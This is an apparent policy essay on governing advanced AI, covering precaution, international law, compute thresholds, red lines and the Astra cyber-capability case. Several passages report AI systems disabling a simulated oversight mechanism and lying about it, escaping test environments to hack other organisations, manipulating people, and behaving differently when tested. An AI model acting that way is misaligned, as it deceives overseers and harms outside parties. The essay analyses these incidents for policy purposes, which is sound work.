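Governments usually make technology safer by learning from accidents. After a plane crash, investigators find the cause and regulators change the rules. That method fails if the first accident is too large to recover from. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control of an AI system would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. Only earlier precautions help when regaining control is impossible. An emergency plan can help in the other cases,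 but containment may not work if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk, according to RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*.

Delay can also do irreversible harm. If a rule holds back for a year a model that would have helped find a new antibiotic, patients whom the drug would have saved may die. Society as a whole can also recover from much of the harm AI has done so far, because hospitals restore their records and companies patch their software. Irreversibility therefore favours precaution only where the possible loss is much larger than the loss from delay, which is plausible for an engineered epidemic but much less so for an attack on one bank.

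The evidence for the premise about speed is good. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, by the time a law that took two years to pass came into force, leading systems could complete tasks at least 11 to 64 times as long as they could when drafting began.

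Rapid change in AI is also a reason to be wary of early rules. Several governments used the amount of computing power spent on training to decide which models needed extra precautions. Developers then found that they could improve a model by letting it use more computing power while answering, which a training threshold does not count. Rapid change therefore favors rules that officials can update within months over detailed rules that only a parliament can change.

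The premise about evidence is the easiest to abuse. If a lack of proof counts as a reason to act, any fear can justify action, and nobody can show that the danger was imaginary. Supporters of early action can answer this only by saying what they would expect to see before a catastrophe, such as dangerous behaviour in laboratories or near misses, and what would make them less worried. Laboratory evidence has become harder to interpret because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so a model that behaves well may be safe or may just be responding to the test.

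Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a $5 million test would add a percent or two at most. The right comparison is between the price of the test and the expected harm it would prevent, not the full harm of a catastrophe. A test that misses the danger prevents no harm and may make things worse by reassuring people.

### What the International AI Safety Report found

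Governments at Bletchley asked for a shared assessment of the science. The second edition of that assessment, the International AI Safety Report 2026 by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February with guidance from more than 100 experts. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report makes no policy recommendations. It covers only evidence published before December 2025, so its account of what AI systems can do is already dated.

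The central idea is the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or even harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The dilemma is worse for some risks than for others.

The evidence that AI helps attackers is fairly strong for cyberattacks. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminals and state-linked groups already use general-purpose models in their operations. But Bengio and colleagues found that AI had mostly made existing kinds of attack faster or larger. They could not tell how much AI had increased the number of attacks, because better detection would also raise the count. It is also unclear whether attackers gain more than defenders, who use the same tools to find and fix flaws.

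Evidence on whether AI helps people make biological and chemical weapons is mixed. OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. In one study, people who had a model without safeguards did substantially better than people who had only the internet on harmless tasks that stand in for steps towards a biological weapon. Earlier studies of this kind found little or no effect, but they were small and used weaker models. Researchers cannot test the question directly because helping volunteers make a real weapon could break national law or a treaty. They disagree about how much the need for equipment and regulated materials still holds novices back.

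In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. The companies acted on incomplete evidence, before harm occurred, and still released the models.

Loss of control has the least direct evidence and the most disagreement. In one laboratory study, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed to actually escape control, especially the ability to carry out long plans reliably. Some experts find human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

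Experiments show that AI-written text can change people's beliefs as well as human writing does, but its use for manipulation was not yet widespread. There is a clear way for failures to spread, because a few models support services in health care, finance and education, but there is little evidence yet of failures spreading between AI agents in real use.

Evidence is thus generally scarcest for the most severe possible harms. The UN panel described the same dilemma in July and put more weight on the danger of waiting. In the United Nations (2026) press release, Guterres said that "the cost of waiting is rising". The agreement between the two assessments is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Bengio chaired one and co-chairs the panel that produced the other.

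### The incidents of summer 2026

The leaders' September Call for Control, published by the President of the Republic of Finland, does not name the cases of unauthorised access it refers to, but several disclosures from the preceding weeks fit its description. According to IBA Global Insight's *AI accountability*, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all revealed that their models had inadvertently hacked other organisations during tests.

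In the most instructive case, an OpenAI model trying to do well on a hacking benchmark ended up inside another company's production database, although its environment had no internet connection and nobody had told it to escape. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Control Failure* draws the lesson for policymakers that an AI agent tends to seek wider access and looser limits whatever its task, because these help with nearly everything.

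Besides the cases in IBA Global Insight, an Anthropic agent tried to manipulate people in a test that the UK's AI Security Institute had permitted, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). The think tank rated this and two other incidents Level 2 on its scale for loss of control. UKTN's *NCSC concerned over unsanctioned actions of frontier AI models* (2026) reported that agents had also tried to attack software supply chains and plant malicious code. The AI Security Institute saw "a shift in the risk landscape", because harm could now come from capable agents inside a developer's own research setting as well as from people misusing public models.

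Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* is more sceptical. It argues that OpenAI's model and Anthropic's model both pursued the goals they had been given, and that the test environments were less reliable than their builders expected. On this view, neither model developed malicious intent or suddenly became uncontrollable.

The two readings hardly disagree about the facts, and both support some early action. A company whose database an AI agent enters has the same problem whether or not the agent meant any harm. If the fault lay in the test environment, better containment is a fairly cheap remedy. The incidents also count against the strongest version of the third premise, because they provided public evidence of a control problem without a catastrophe. They are much weaker evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. The Institute for Security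 and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic assessed the risk of significantly harmful outcomes from misaligned actions by the model as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The right decision may depend on whether "very low" means one in a thousand or one in a million.

### When waiting pays

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has a 1 in 200 chance each year of causing a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $5 billion a year. A testing programme would lower the chance by a fifth, reducing the expected loss by $1 billion a year. The programme costs $400 million a year from the day the government decides on it, but it has no effect for the first two years, while officials hire testers and build the tests.

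Over ten years the programme costs $4 billion and gives eight years of protection worth $8 billion, so the government gains $4 billion by starting now. If the chance is ten times smaller, 1 in 2,000 a year, the protection is worth only $800 million and the programme loses $3.2 billion. It would then have to cost less than $80 million a year to be worthwhile. At its actual cost of $400 million a year, the programme breaks even if the yearly chance is 1 in 400.

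Now suppose the government thinks the two chances are equally likely to be right. The table gives its net gain over the ten years, in billions of dollars, ignoring interest and the cost of research.

| Decision | Chance is 1 in 200 | Chance is 1 in 2,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start now and continue for ten years | +4.0 | −3.2 | +0.4 |
| Wait three years for research that settles the question, then start only if the chance is 1 in 200 | +2.2 | 0 | +1.1 |
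| Wait three years, learn nothing, then start anyway | +2.2 | −2.3 | −0.05 |
| Start now, but stop after three years if research shows the chance is 1 in 2,000 | +4.0 | −1.1 | +1.45 |

If the government cannot stop the programme once it has begun, waiting is better, provided the research settles the question. Avoiding ten years of spending on a small danger is worth more than three extra years of protection against a large one. Starting now is better if the government thinks the higher chance is more than about 64% likely. It is also better if the government would learn nothing from the research, because waiting would then only waste time.

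The option to end the programme after three years makes starting it now better than waiting, provided the higher estimate of the danger is at least about 38% likely to be correct. Starting now is therefore better even if the higher and lower estimates are equally likely. If the danger turns out to be small, the government will have spent $1.1 billion, but if it is large, the government will not have lost three years.

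The weak point of such calculations is the assumed cost of the catastrophe. If it were $10 trillion instead of $1 trillion, a 1 in 2,000 chance would justify the same measures that a 1 in 200 chance did before. Anyone can therefore justify an expensive measure by assuming a bigger disaster, and there is no agreed figure for human extinction. The example is more useful for showing what governments should ask about a measure, especially whether they would learn anything by waiting and whether they could undo the measure later.

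### What international law already requires

In 1992, governments included a version of the argument for early action in the Rio Declaration on Environment and Development. Under Principle 15, when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation. This is the best-known wording of the *precautionary principle*. The words "cost-effective" allow for a calculation like the one above, and the principle doesn't specify how much evidence is enough.

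Martin argues in *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan* that the precautionary principle requires steps now, because there is a non-trivial possibility that artificial general intelligence could threaten humanity's existence. But the Rio Declaration is not a treaty, and its Principle 15 concerns the environment. Precaution would bind governments on AI only if it were a general rule of international law, and governments have long disagreed about whether it is. In a trade dispute over hormone-treated beef in the 1990s, the European side argued that precaution was such a rule, the United States called it only an approach, and the World Trade Organization's appeal body declined to decide.

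The duty to prevent cross-border harm has a firmer basis, since tribunals have enforced it. Fumes from a smelter at Trail in Canada damaged land in the United States, and arbitrators held Canada responsible. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for the damage that mines in its waters did to British warships, because Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning. *The Obligation Within the Obligation* (Okwori, 2026) describes how the duty has since spread from environmental law to other fields.

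A state's duty is to act with *due diligence*, or reasonable care, rather than to guarantee that no harm occurs. A post from Columbia Law School explains this standard in connection with the International Court's opinion on climate change. If an American company's AI agent disabled a hospital in Kenya, Kenya would need to show that American officials knew or should have known of the danger and failed to take reasonable steps. After the disclosures of summer 2026, any government that hosts a frontier developer would find it harder to claim ignorance.

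States still dispute whether the duty of due diligence is binding in cyberspace, where most harm from an AI agent would begin. Okwori reports that Israel, Canada and the United Kingdom treat it as voluntary, and argues that it should include monitoring networks. A similar duty for AI would require governments to know what their developers' systems were doing, which raises questions about privacy and state capacity.

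Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, argue that, given technology leaders' warnings about AI, international legal efforts to regulate it are urgently needed. Harold Hongju Koh has worked on the closely related problem of how international law applies to cyber operations. He belongs to the group of lawyers who formed the Oxford Process, whose statements on the subject each drew more than 100 signatories, according to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*.

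Both steps from warnings to law can be disputed. First, President Trump regards the warnings as exaggerated, and a chief executive's alarm is at best indirect evidence of the size of a risk. Second, a government that considers the existing duty voluntary in cyberspace would have to accept a new rule, or change its view of that duty, before anyone could hold it to account.

### The case against acting early

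Someone can take these dangers seriously and still oppose early rules. One reason is that legislators may guess wrong and then be unable to correct the mistake. If they require tests for the dangers they can imagine today, developers will hire staff and build systems for those tests, and auditors will make a living from them. These people will all have reasons to keep the tests even after the main danger has changed, and the money and attention spent on the tests will not be available for the new danger.

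Early rules can also delay benefits, for example in cybersecurity. The ability that lets an attacker find a flaw also lets a hospital's engineers find and fix it first, and Bengio and colleagues warn that overly broad restrictions could slow the spread of defensive tools. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, is a weaker example. The UN panel notes that more than 3 million researchers use the protein structures it predicted, but AlphaFold is a specialised system that most rules for frontier models would not cover.

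An agreement on early measures would be weaker if the leading AI countries did not sign it. According to the UN panel, the United States has 75% of the computing power among the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, so an agreement among all other countries would cover only a tenth of it. If only one of the two accepted limits, it could lose its lead, and the most capable models would then come from the less careful country. A petition quoted by Common Dreams describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" on both companies and countries.

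Finally, rules meant to restrain AI companies can protect them from smaller competitors. If testing, audits and legal advice cost $20 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with $200 million spends 10%. A large company may sincerely support such a rule and still profit when a smaller rival gives up. With fewer developers, more hospitals and banks would also depend on the same few models, which would increase the risk of failures spreading among them.

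### Measures that produce information and then expire

These objections apply much more strongly to some measures than to others. A ban on a type of model delays its benefits for as long as the ban lasts, while a 30-day test before each release keeps users about a month behind where they would have been. That delay is a real loss, but a small one if the test has a fair chance of finding a serious fault.

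The problem of non-signatories is also smaller for measures that a developer would want anyway. A company that stops its agents from breaking out of test environments loses little ground to a rival in another country, and it keeps them from hacking its own customers. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* argues more broadly that no responsible country wants to unleash a catastrophe, and that this shared interest in self-preservation may make cooperation possible where formal regulation is not. The argument is convincing for keeping the most powerful models away from terrorists, but weaker for any limit that would make one side lose its lead, particularly as each would struggle to check whether the other was complying.

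Governments can avoid some of the harm to competition by applying the duties only to developers of frontier models. A start-up that builds an app on someone else's model would then have nothing to file. A well-funded newcomer that trains its own frontier model would still have to comply, but the tests would be a small part of its costs.

Because governments may misjudge the risks of advanced AI, they should begin with measures that produce information, such as incident reports, tests and access for outside evaluators. These are useful even if the danger turns out to be small, because governments would use them to find that out. They also help a government learn while it waits to decide on further measures. Without required reports, it may know little more in three years than it does today.

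Legislators can then make the measures expire after, say, three years unless they vote to renew them. This would put the last row of the table into law. It works only if someone is prepared to let the measure lapse, and the officials who run a programme are rarely the first to suggest closing it. Legislators can make this easier by writing down at the start which findings would justify ending the measure. For example, a containment rule might lapse if independent testers tried for two years to get agents out of developers' test environments and never succeeded. A useful measure can also lapse because parliament is busy with something else.

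Information alone also does not prevent harm. If a tester finds that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, the finding protects people only if it obliges someone to withhold the model.

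## Setting the trigger: thresholds and red lines

A test result obliges a developer to act only if someone has decided in advance which result is bad enough. Governments, companies and scientists have proposed four triggers: the computing power used to train a model, what the model can do, the estimated risk of harm, and behaviours or uses that are banned outright. In practice, these triggers differ mainly in how early anyone can tell that a model has met them.

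| Trigger | Example | When someone can know |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^25 FLOP | Before training starts |
| Measured capability | Attacks well-protected computers without human guidance | After tests, during or after training |
| Estimated risk | A yearly chance above 1 in 200 of a mass-casualty attack (invented figure) | Once analysts agree on their assumptions |
| Red line on a behaviour | Copies itself without permission | When a test provokes it or it happens |
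| Red line on a use | Decides to launch nuclear weapons | When someone plans or orders that use |

### Counting the computing power

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. EU regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is as capable as the most advanced models and poses systemic risk. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU threshold.

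Engineers usually estimate the number this way:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. The factor of 6 arises because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust that parameter.

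Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 3.6 times the EU's threshold and about a third of California's. A model trained on the same amount of text would reach the EU threshold at about 111 billion parameters and the Californian threshold at about 1.1 trillion.

For a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, the formula gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, the same figure the Commission's experts gave, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Another of the Commission's example models took 370,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 490 trillion operations per second on each chip. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach the EU threshold in about 24 days and the Californian one in about eight months.

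Compute is attractive as a trigger mainly because a developer can calculate a model's training compute before training begins, and a regulator can compare the declared figure with the developer's chip purchases and electricity bills. The think tank ICFG called compute a "quantifiable, measurable lever" and urged governments at Seoul to recognise a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, also recommends a compute threshold, above which an international body would oversee audits of models, security and company governance.

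Compute is a much poorer guide to danger. Researchers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same number of operations, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold. Developers also get large gains from later training, in which a model that has already learned to predict text practises tasks such as coding. Both laws count the developer's own later training, but training that adds little to the total compute can make a model much more capable.

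Neither law counts the computation used to run a model after training. By the usual estimate, the 400-billion-parameter model needs about 800 billion FLOP for each token it writes, so a 1,000-token answer takes 8 × 10^14 FLOP. An agent running on the same model that writes 10 million tokens while searching a bank's software for flaws uses 10,000 times as much. The agent may well find flaws that the short answer would miss, but the model's training total is still 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

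The rules for modified models leave another gap. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, that threshold is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. On that wording, a company could train the model with another 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP without becoming its provider, even though the extra training alone exceeds the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

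The EU partly makes up for these weaknesses by treating the compute threshold as only a presumption. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that its model is less capable than presumed. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced models. These rules make compute a reasonable way to decide which developers have to test their models, but they don't specify which test results should cause alarm.

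### What governments and companies promised in Seoul

In their statement at the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers said they planned to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe without safeguards, and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit of February 2025. The UK government announced this as countries "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds", but the ministers could keep their promise without adopting any of the proposals.

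The companies promised more in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signatory agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced, explain how it chose them, and give specific examples of intolerable situations. Each also agreed to monitor how close its models were to the thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below them. The text's last line adds a useful requirement: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

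Each company chooses its own thresholds, though it should take input from its home government "as appropriate" and align the thresholds with relevant international agreements that its government has joined. The clause on international agreements has had little effect on numerical thresholds so far, because two and a half years after the Seoul summit, governments have not agreed on any shared figure for capability or risk.

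Signatories of the Paris Declaration of November 2026 committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, according to the Dutch government's copy. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, which would at least let countries compare results. The declaration gives no threshold and no date for setting one. The existing figures are in domestic laws, and the EU and California thresholds differ by a factor of ten even on compute, the easiest of the four to measure.

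Part of the difficulty is vocabulary. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an OECD.AI account of discussions around the Paris summit, notes that the different types of threshold have no universally accepted definitions. Some people use "capability threshold" for an ability alone, while others include the safeguards that the ability should trigger. Two governments could therefore agree on a capability threshold and later find that only one of them thought it had committed to safeguards.

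### Two companies, one danger

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have a threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says a model reaches the company's highest level, Critical, if it can use suitable tools and access to find new security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them "without a person guiding each step". On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was the first model it had placed at this level.

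The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets a threshold for models that give attackers enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. OpenAI's threshold depends instead on what the model can do without human guidance and how well protected its targets are.

Suppose a model cannot break into a well-protected system without human guidance, but it makes 5,000 moderately skilled criminals three times as productive. It could cross Google's threshold without coming near OpenAI's Critical level. A model that attacks well-protected systems but needs equipment only a few governments own would reach the Critical level, yet Google's analysts might conclude that it adds little expected harm.

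The gap is narrower than this comparison suggests, because OpenAI also has a lower level, High, for models that make attacks easier to scale. But if a minister heard that one company's model had crossed its cyber threshold and another's had not, the minister would learn very little about which model was more dangerous. The companies' duties at each level also differ, so a common scale would have to match both the levels and the duties.

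Thresholds for biological weapons are also hard to compare. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found that companies' thresholds are mostly qualitative. The common phrase "meaningful uplift", which refers to how much a model helps someone make a weapon, identifies the right concern but doesn't specify an amount. Companies could therefore disagree about whether raising a novice's chance of finishing a laboratory step from 10% to 15% is meaningful or negligible.

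### From capability to risk

Governments want to limit the chance of harm, which depends only partly on a model's capabilities. Jackson and colleagues describe capabilities as sources of risk and say that the harm also depends on how many people want to attack, what else they need, and how well their targets can defend themselves. For example, a model that can explain how to grow a pathogen is less dangerous if laboratories check every DNA order.

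To estimate risk, analysts can break an attack into steps and estimate the probability of success at each. Suppose, for illustration, that ten groups a year try to make a pathogen. Each must complete four steps, and without AI each step has a 10% chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks is 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 a year, or about one every thousand years.

Now a model raises the chance of success on two laboratory steps to 30% each. The expected number becomes 10 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 a year, or about 1 in 111. If the government had set its threshold at 1 in 200, the model would exceed it. But if the analysts put those two chances at 20%, just ten percentage points lower, the expected number would be 0.004 a year, or 1 in 250, and the model would pass.

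The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent, which is probably wrong. A group with one good microbiologist is more likely to succeed at all four steps. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models make the same assumption and that it is rarely justified. Accounting for dependence between quantities takes a lot of work, because the number of possible pairs rises from ten with five quantities to 45 with ten.

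Nuclear engineers have used such calculations since the 1970s with more success, because they know most of the ways a valve or pump can fail. A general-purpose model can fail in ways nobody has listed, and the OECD.AI account warns against relying on the analogy with nuclear power and aviation. The calculation is still useful for AI because it shows which step matters most and where experts disagree. But it is a weak legal trigger, since a developer can stay under the threshold by choosing a slightly more optimistic estimate.

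No government has set a full risk threshold, which would need a numerical probability as well as a level of severity. Legislators have so far described probability only in words. SB 53, for example, sets the severity at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material".

### Red lines

A red line prohibits something outright, which avoids the calculations a threshold requires. The World Economic Forum (2025) distinguishes red lines on harmful uses of AI by people from red lines on the behaviour of AI systems themselves, such as replicating without authorisation or breaking into computers. Red lines appeal to diplomats because two rival governments may agree to prohibit a short list of things neither wants, even if they can't agree on how to regulate everything else.

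Scientists drew up an early list. Researchers from China and the West meet in a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety, or IDAIS. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page on the series, lists the computer scientists Andrew Yao, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among those who signed its statements. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed five red lines, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). No AI system should:

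- be able to make copies of itself or improve itself unless a human explicitly approves and helps;
- take actions to unduly increase its power and influence;
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
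- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross any of the other four.

The last red line protects the others, because inspectors cannot enforce any of them on a model that reliably hides its capabilities. The scientists also wanted to place the burden of proof on developers rather than regulators, so that developers would have to show that a system would not cross a red line.

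The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the next IDAIS meeting in Venice in September 2024, proposed early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. Models below these levels would need only limited testing. Above them, a developer would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the system is safe. States could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before further training or release. This arrangement is sensible because a red line does little to prevent harm if people notice it only after a model has crossed it.

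The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* brought the idea to the United Nations in September 2025. The French AI safety group CeSIA and the policy organisation The Future Society run the campaign. According to the campaign, more than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations support it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award and the Chinese developer Z.ai. The supporters urged governments to agree on red lines with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026.

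The campaign gives examples of red lines without endorsing any particular one. The uses it suggests banning include AI in nuclear launch decisions, weapons that kill without meaningful human control, social scoring and mass surveillance, AI that poses as human, and mass manipulation by systems more persuasive than human experts. It also wants protections for children. Its examples of AI behaviour to prohibit include self-replication, help with weapons of mass destruction, systems that people cannot shut down immediately once they lose control of them, and the uncontrolled release of agents that can attack critical infrastructure.

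As of early December 2026, governments have reached no such agreement, and less than four weeks of the year remain. The campaign had hoped that states would endorse initial red lines at the New Delhi summit in February and that the Geneva Dialogue would set out a list in July. Three days before Geneva, the human rights group GPD (2026) was still calling on governments to commit to red lines. Even the campaign's plan for the end of the year was more modest than its headline demand. The campaign aimed for either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a statement by willing states launching them, and both would come well before any enforcement.

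The campaign has held six workshops in five countries and says the same six areas of risk kept coming up at them. Governments had already accepted a few limits on how AI is used before the campaign began. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation in 2021 that opposes using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons. There has been much less progress on limiting what AI systems themselves may do.

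The campaign's claim that Vice President Vance is among the leaders who have voiced support for binding international guardrails is hard to accept, because he told delegates in Paris in 2025 that America would not accept foreign governments tightening rules on its companies. In September 2026, Trump told the General Assembly that his government rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026).

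Supporters reply that binding agreements have been possible without the largest powers. A coalition of middle powers and civil society groups produced the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, although major military powers refused to join. The comparison is limited because a country that gives up landmines removes them from its own territory whatever others do, while a ban on dangerous models in Norway would not affect a developer in California.

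### Could two inspectors disagree?

The first Beijing line bars AI systems from being able to copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to keep a service running overnight, and an engineer has given it general permission to start new jobs on the company's rented servers. When one server slows down, the agent copies its own model to a second server and continues there.

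The red line's wording does not specify whether approval must cover each copy, so two inspectors can both read it correctly and still disagree about whether the agent crossed it. One says it did because nobody approved that particular copy, while the other says the engineer approved it in advance by giving general permission.

The inspectors would disagree about other words too. The line applies to a system that is *able* to copy itself, and any agent with access to a file can easily copy it. Whether a system can copy itself may therefore depend more on the company's access controls than on the model. The phrase "approval *and* assistance" implies that an agent that had permission but did all the work itself would also be in breach. If an agent wrote a tenth of the code that trained its successor, the inspectors would have to decide whether it had improved itself.

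The Global Call's version drops "assistance" and prohibits only *significant* self-improvement. That removes one argument and starts another about what is significant.

A clearer rule might forbid any model from copying its weights to a computer outside a registered list unless a named person has approved that copy. Two inspectors with the same server logs should agree on whether a model broke this rule. But the rule is much narrower. It doesn't cover self-improvement or copies between registered computers, and inspectors would find a breach only after the model had made the copy. Negotiators can usually make a red line clearer by narrowing it, so they would probably need several narrow rules to replace the one broad sentence.

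The Beijing line on cyberattacks has a more immediate problem. On a plain reading, a model that meets OpenAI's Critical definition can carry out damaging attacks on its own, so Astra would be over the line. OpenAI's response was to require stronger safeguards for release. A government that wants its hospitals to find their security flaws before attackers do might prefer that response to a ban, because a red line on the ability itself would also deny the model to defenders. A red line on release without safeguards could still let them use it.

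### Calling states together

The leaders behind the September 2026 Call for Control proposed a milder consequence, which would require states to meet but would not require anyone to stop anything. In the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland, they ask UN members to explore an institution that could, among other things, "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The Commission supports the idea. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has pledged to keep seeking an international agreement despite American resistance.

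The Call does not name any thresholds. Before it could work, states would have to choose some and then decide who measures, how much error to allow for, and how quickly to meet.

Developers can test a model earliest and at the lowest cost, but they also have the strongest reason to find that it falls just under the threshold. Macron told the General Assembly that countries must be able to audit models themselves "rather than depend on a handful of private actors". Few countries are close to being able to do this. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the EU gained the power to demand access to frontier models in August 2026. A new UN institution would start with fewer staff, and it could examine an American or Chinese model only if the developer or its government agreed.

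The margin for error matters because each test only samples a model's performance. Suppose states agree to meet when a model can complete half of a given class of cyberattacks, and testers see it succeed in 46 out of 100 attempts. Its true success rate could plausibly be from 36% to 56%, so it may already be above the threshold. With 1,000 attempts and the same success rate, the range would shrink to about 43% to 49%. More attempts would not correct an underestimate if the testers gave the model poor tools or if it performed below its ability because it detected the test.

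States could deal with this by meeting when the top of the range reaches the threshold, or by setting an early-warning level at, say, 40%. Either rule would cause false alarms, and after several meetings about models that turned out to be harmless, ministers might start sending junior officials in their place.

OpenAI's Astra model shows how little time there might be between the first warning that a model could reach a threshold and the conclusion that it has. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in the model and slowed its work. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold. Two weeks later, the company concluded that it did.

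The finding came 25 days after the first warning. If states had met right after that warning, they would have had time to influence OpenAI's plans but little evidence to discuss. If they had waited for the finding, OpenAI would already have decided which safeguards it thought sufficient. An institution that needed a month's notice could not have met until after the finding. The best arrangement is probably a call among technical officials within a few days of a warning, with ministers joining only if the officials cannot agree that the developer has the danger under control.

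### How thresholds fail

The simplest failure is to set the line too late. The Beijing scientists wanted working tests for their red lines before there was a meaningful risk of any model crossing them. The Seoul ministers hoped to have proposals by February 2025. Nineteen months after that date, OpenAI found that Astra met the company's highest cyber threshold. Governments still had no shared definition they could use to check that finding or judge OpenAI's response.

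A threshold set on time can still become outdated. The EU chose 10^25 FLOP in 2023 to single out the few most advanced models. By April 2026, tens of models were due to pass it within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). If 36 officials have to watch 36 models, with one official for each, the most dangerous model gets no more attention than the rest.

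The Commission must adjust the threshold when technology changes, and it can do so without a new law. Experts and EU governments had urged it to, but as of April it had not committed to an update. ICFG's *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit* argues that the threshold should mark the limit of what people understand, and so should rise once models above it have proved safe. That is a good reason to raise it, but France and Germany want a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). It would be unclear from a higher threshold alone which reason had led the Commission to raise it.

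Companies face the same temptation more directly, because they write the thresholds that bind them. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework that defined the Critical level as Astra approached that level. OpenAI may not have been loosening its rules. It had just learned from a serious incident, and its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs, which suggests it wasn't trying to avoid effort. The Seoul commitments also allow companies to change their approach if they publish their reasons.

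Still, a company under commercial pressure can always find reasons to loosen a threshold, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether it is correcting a mistake or making an excuse. One remedy would be to apply looser thresholds only to models whose training begins after the change, while applying stricter ones immediately. Another would be to have an independent body approve any loosening, but the Seoul text requires neither of these measures.

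## Testing models before and after release

A capability threshold has no effect until someone tests whether a model has reached it. AI companies and governments have promised such tests since 2024, and their promises have become more specific.

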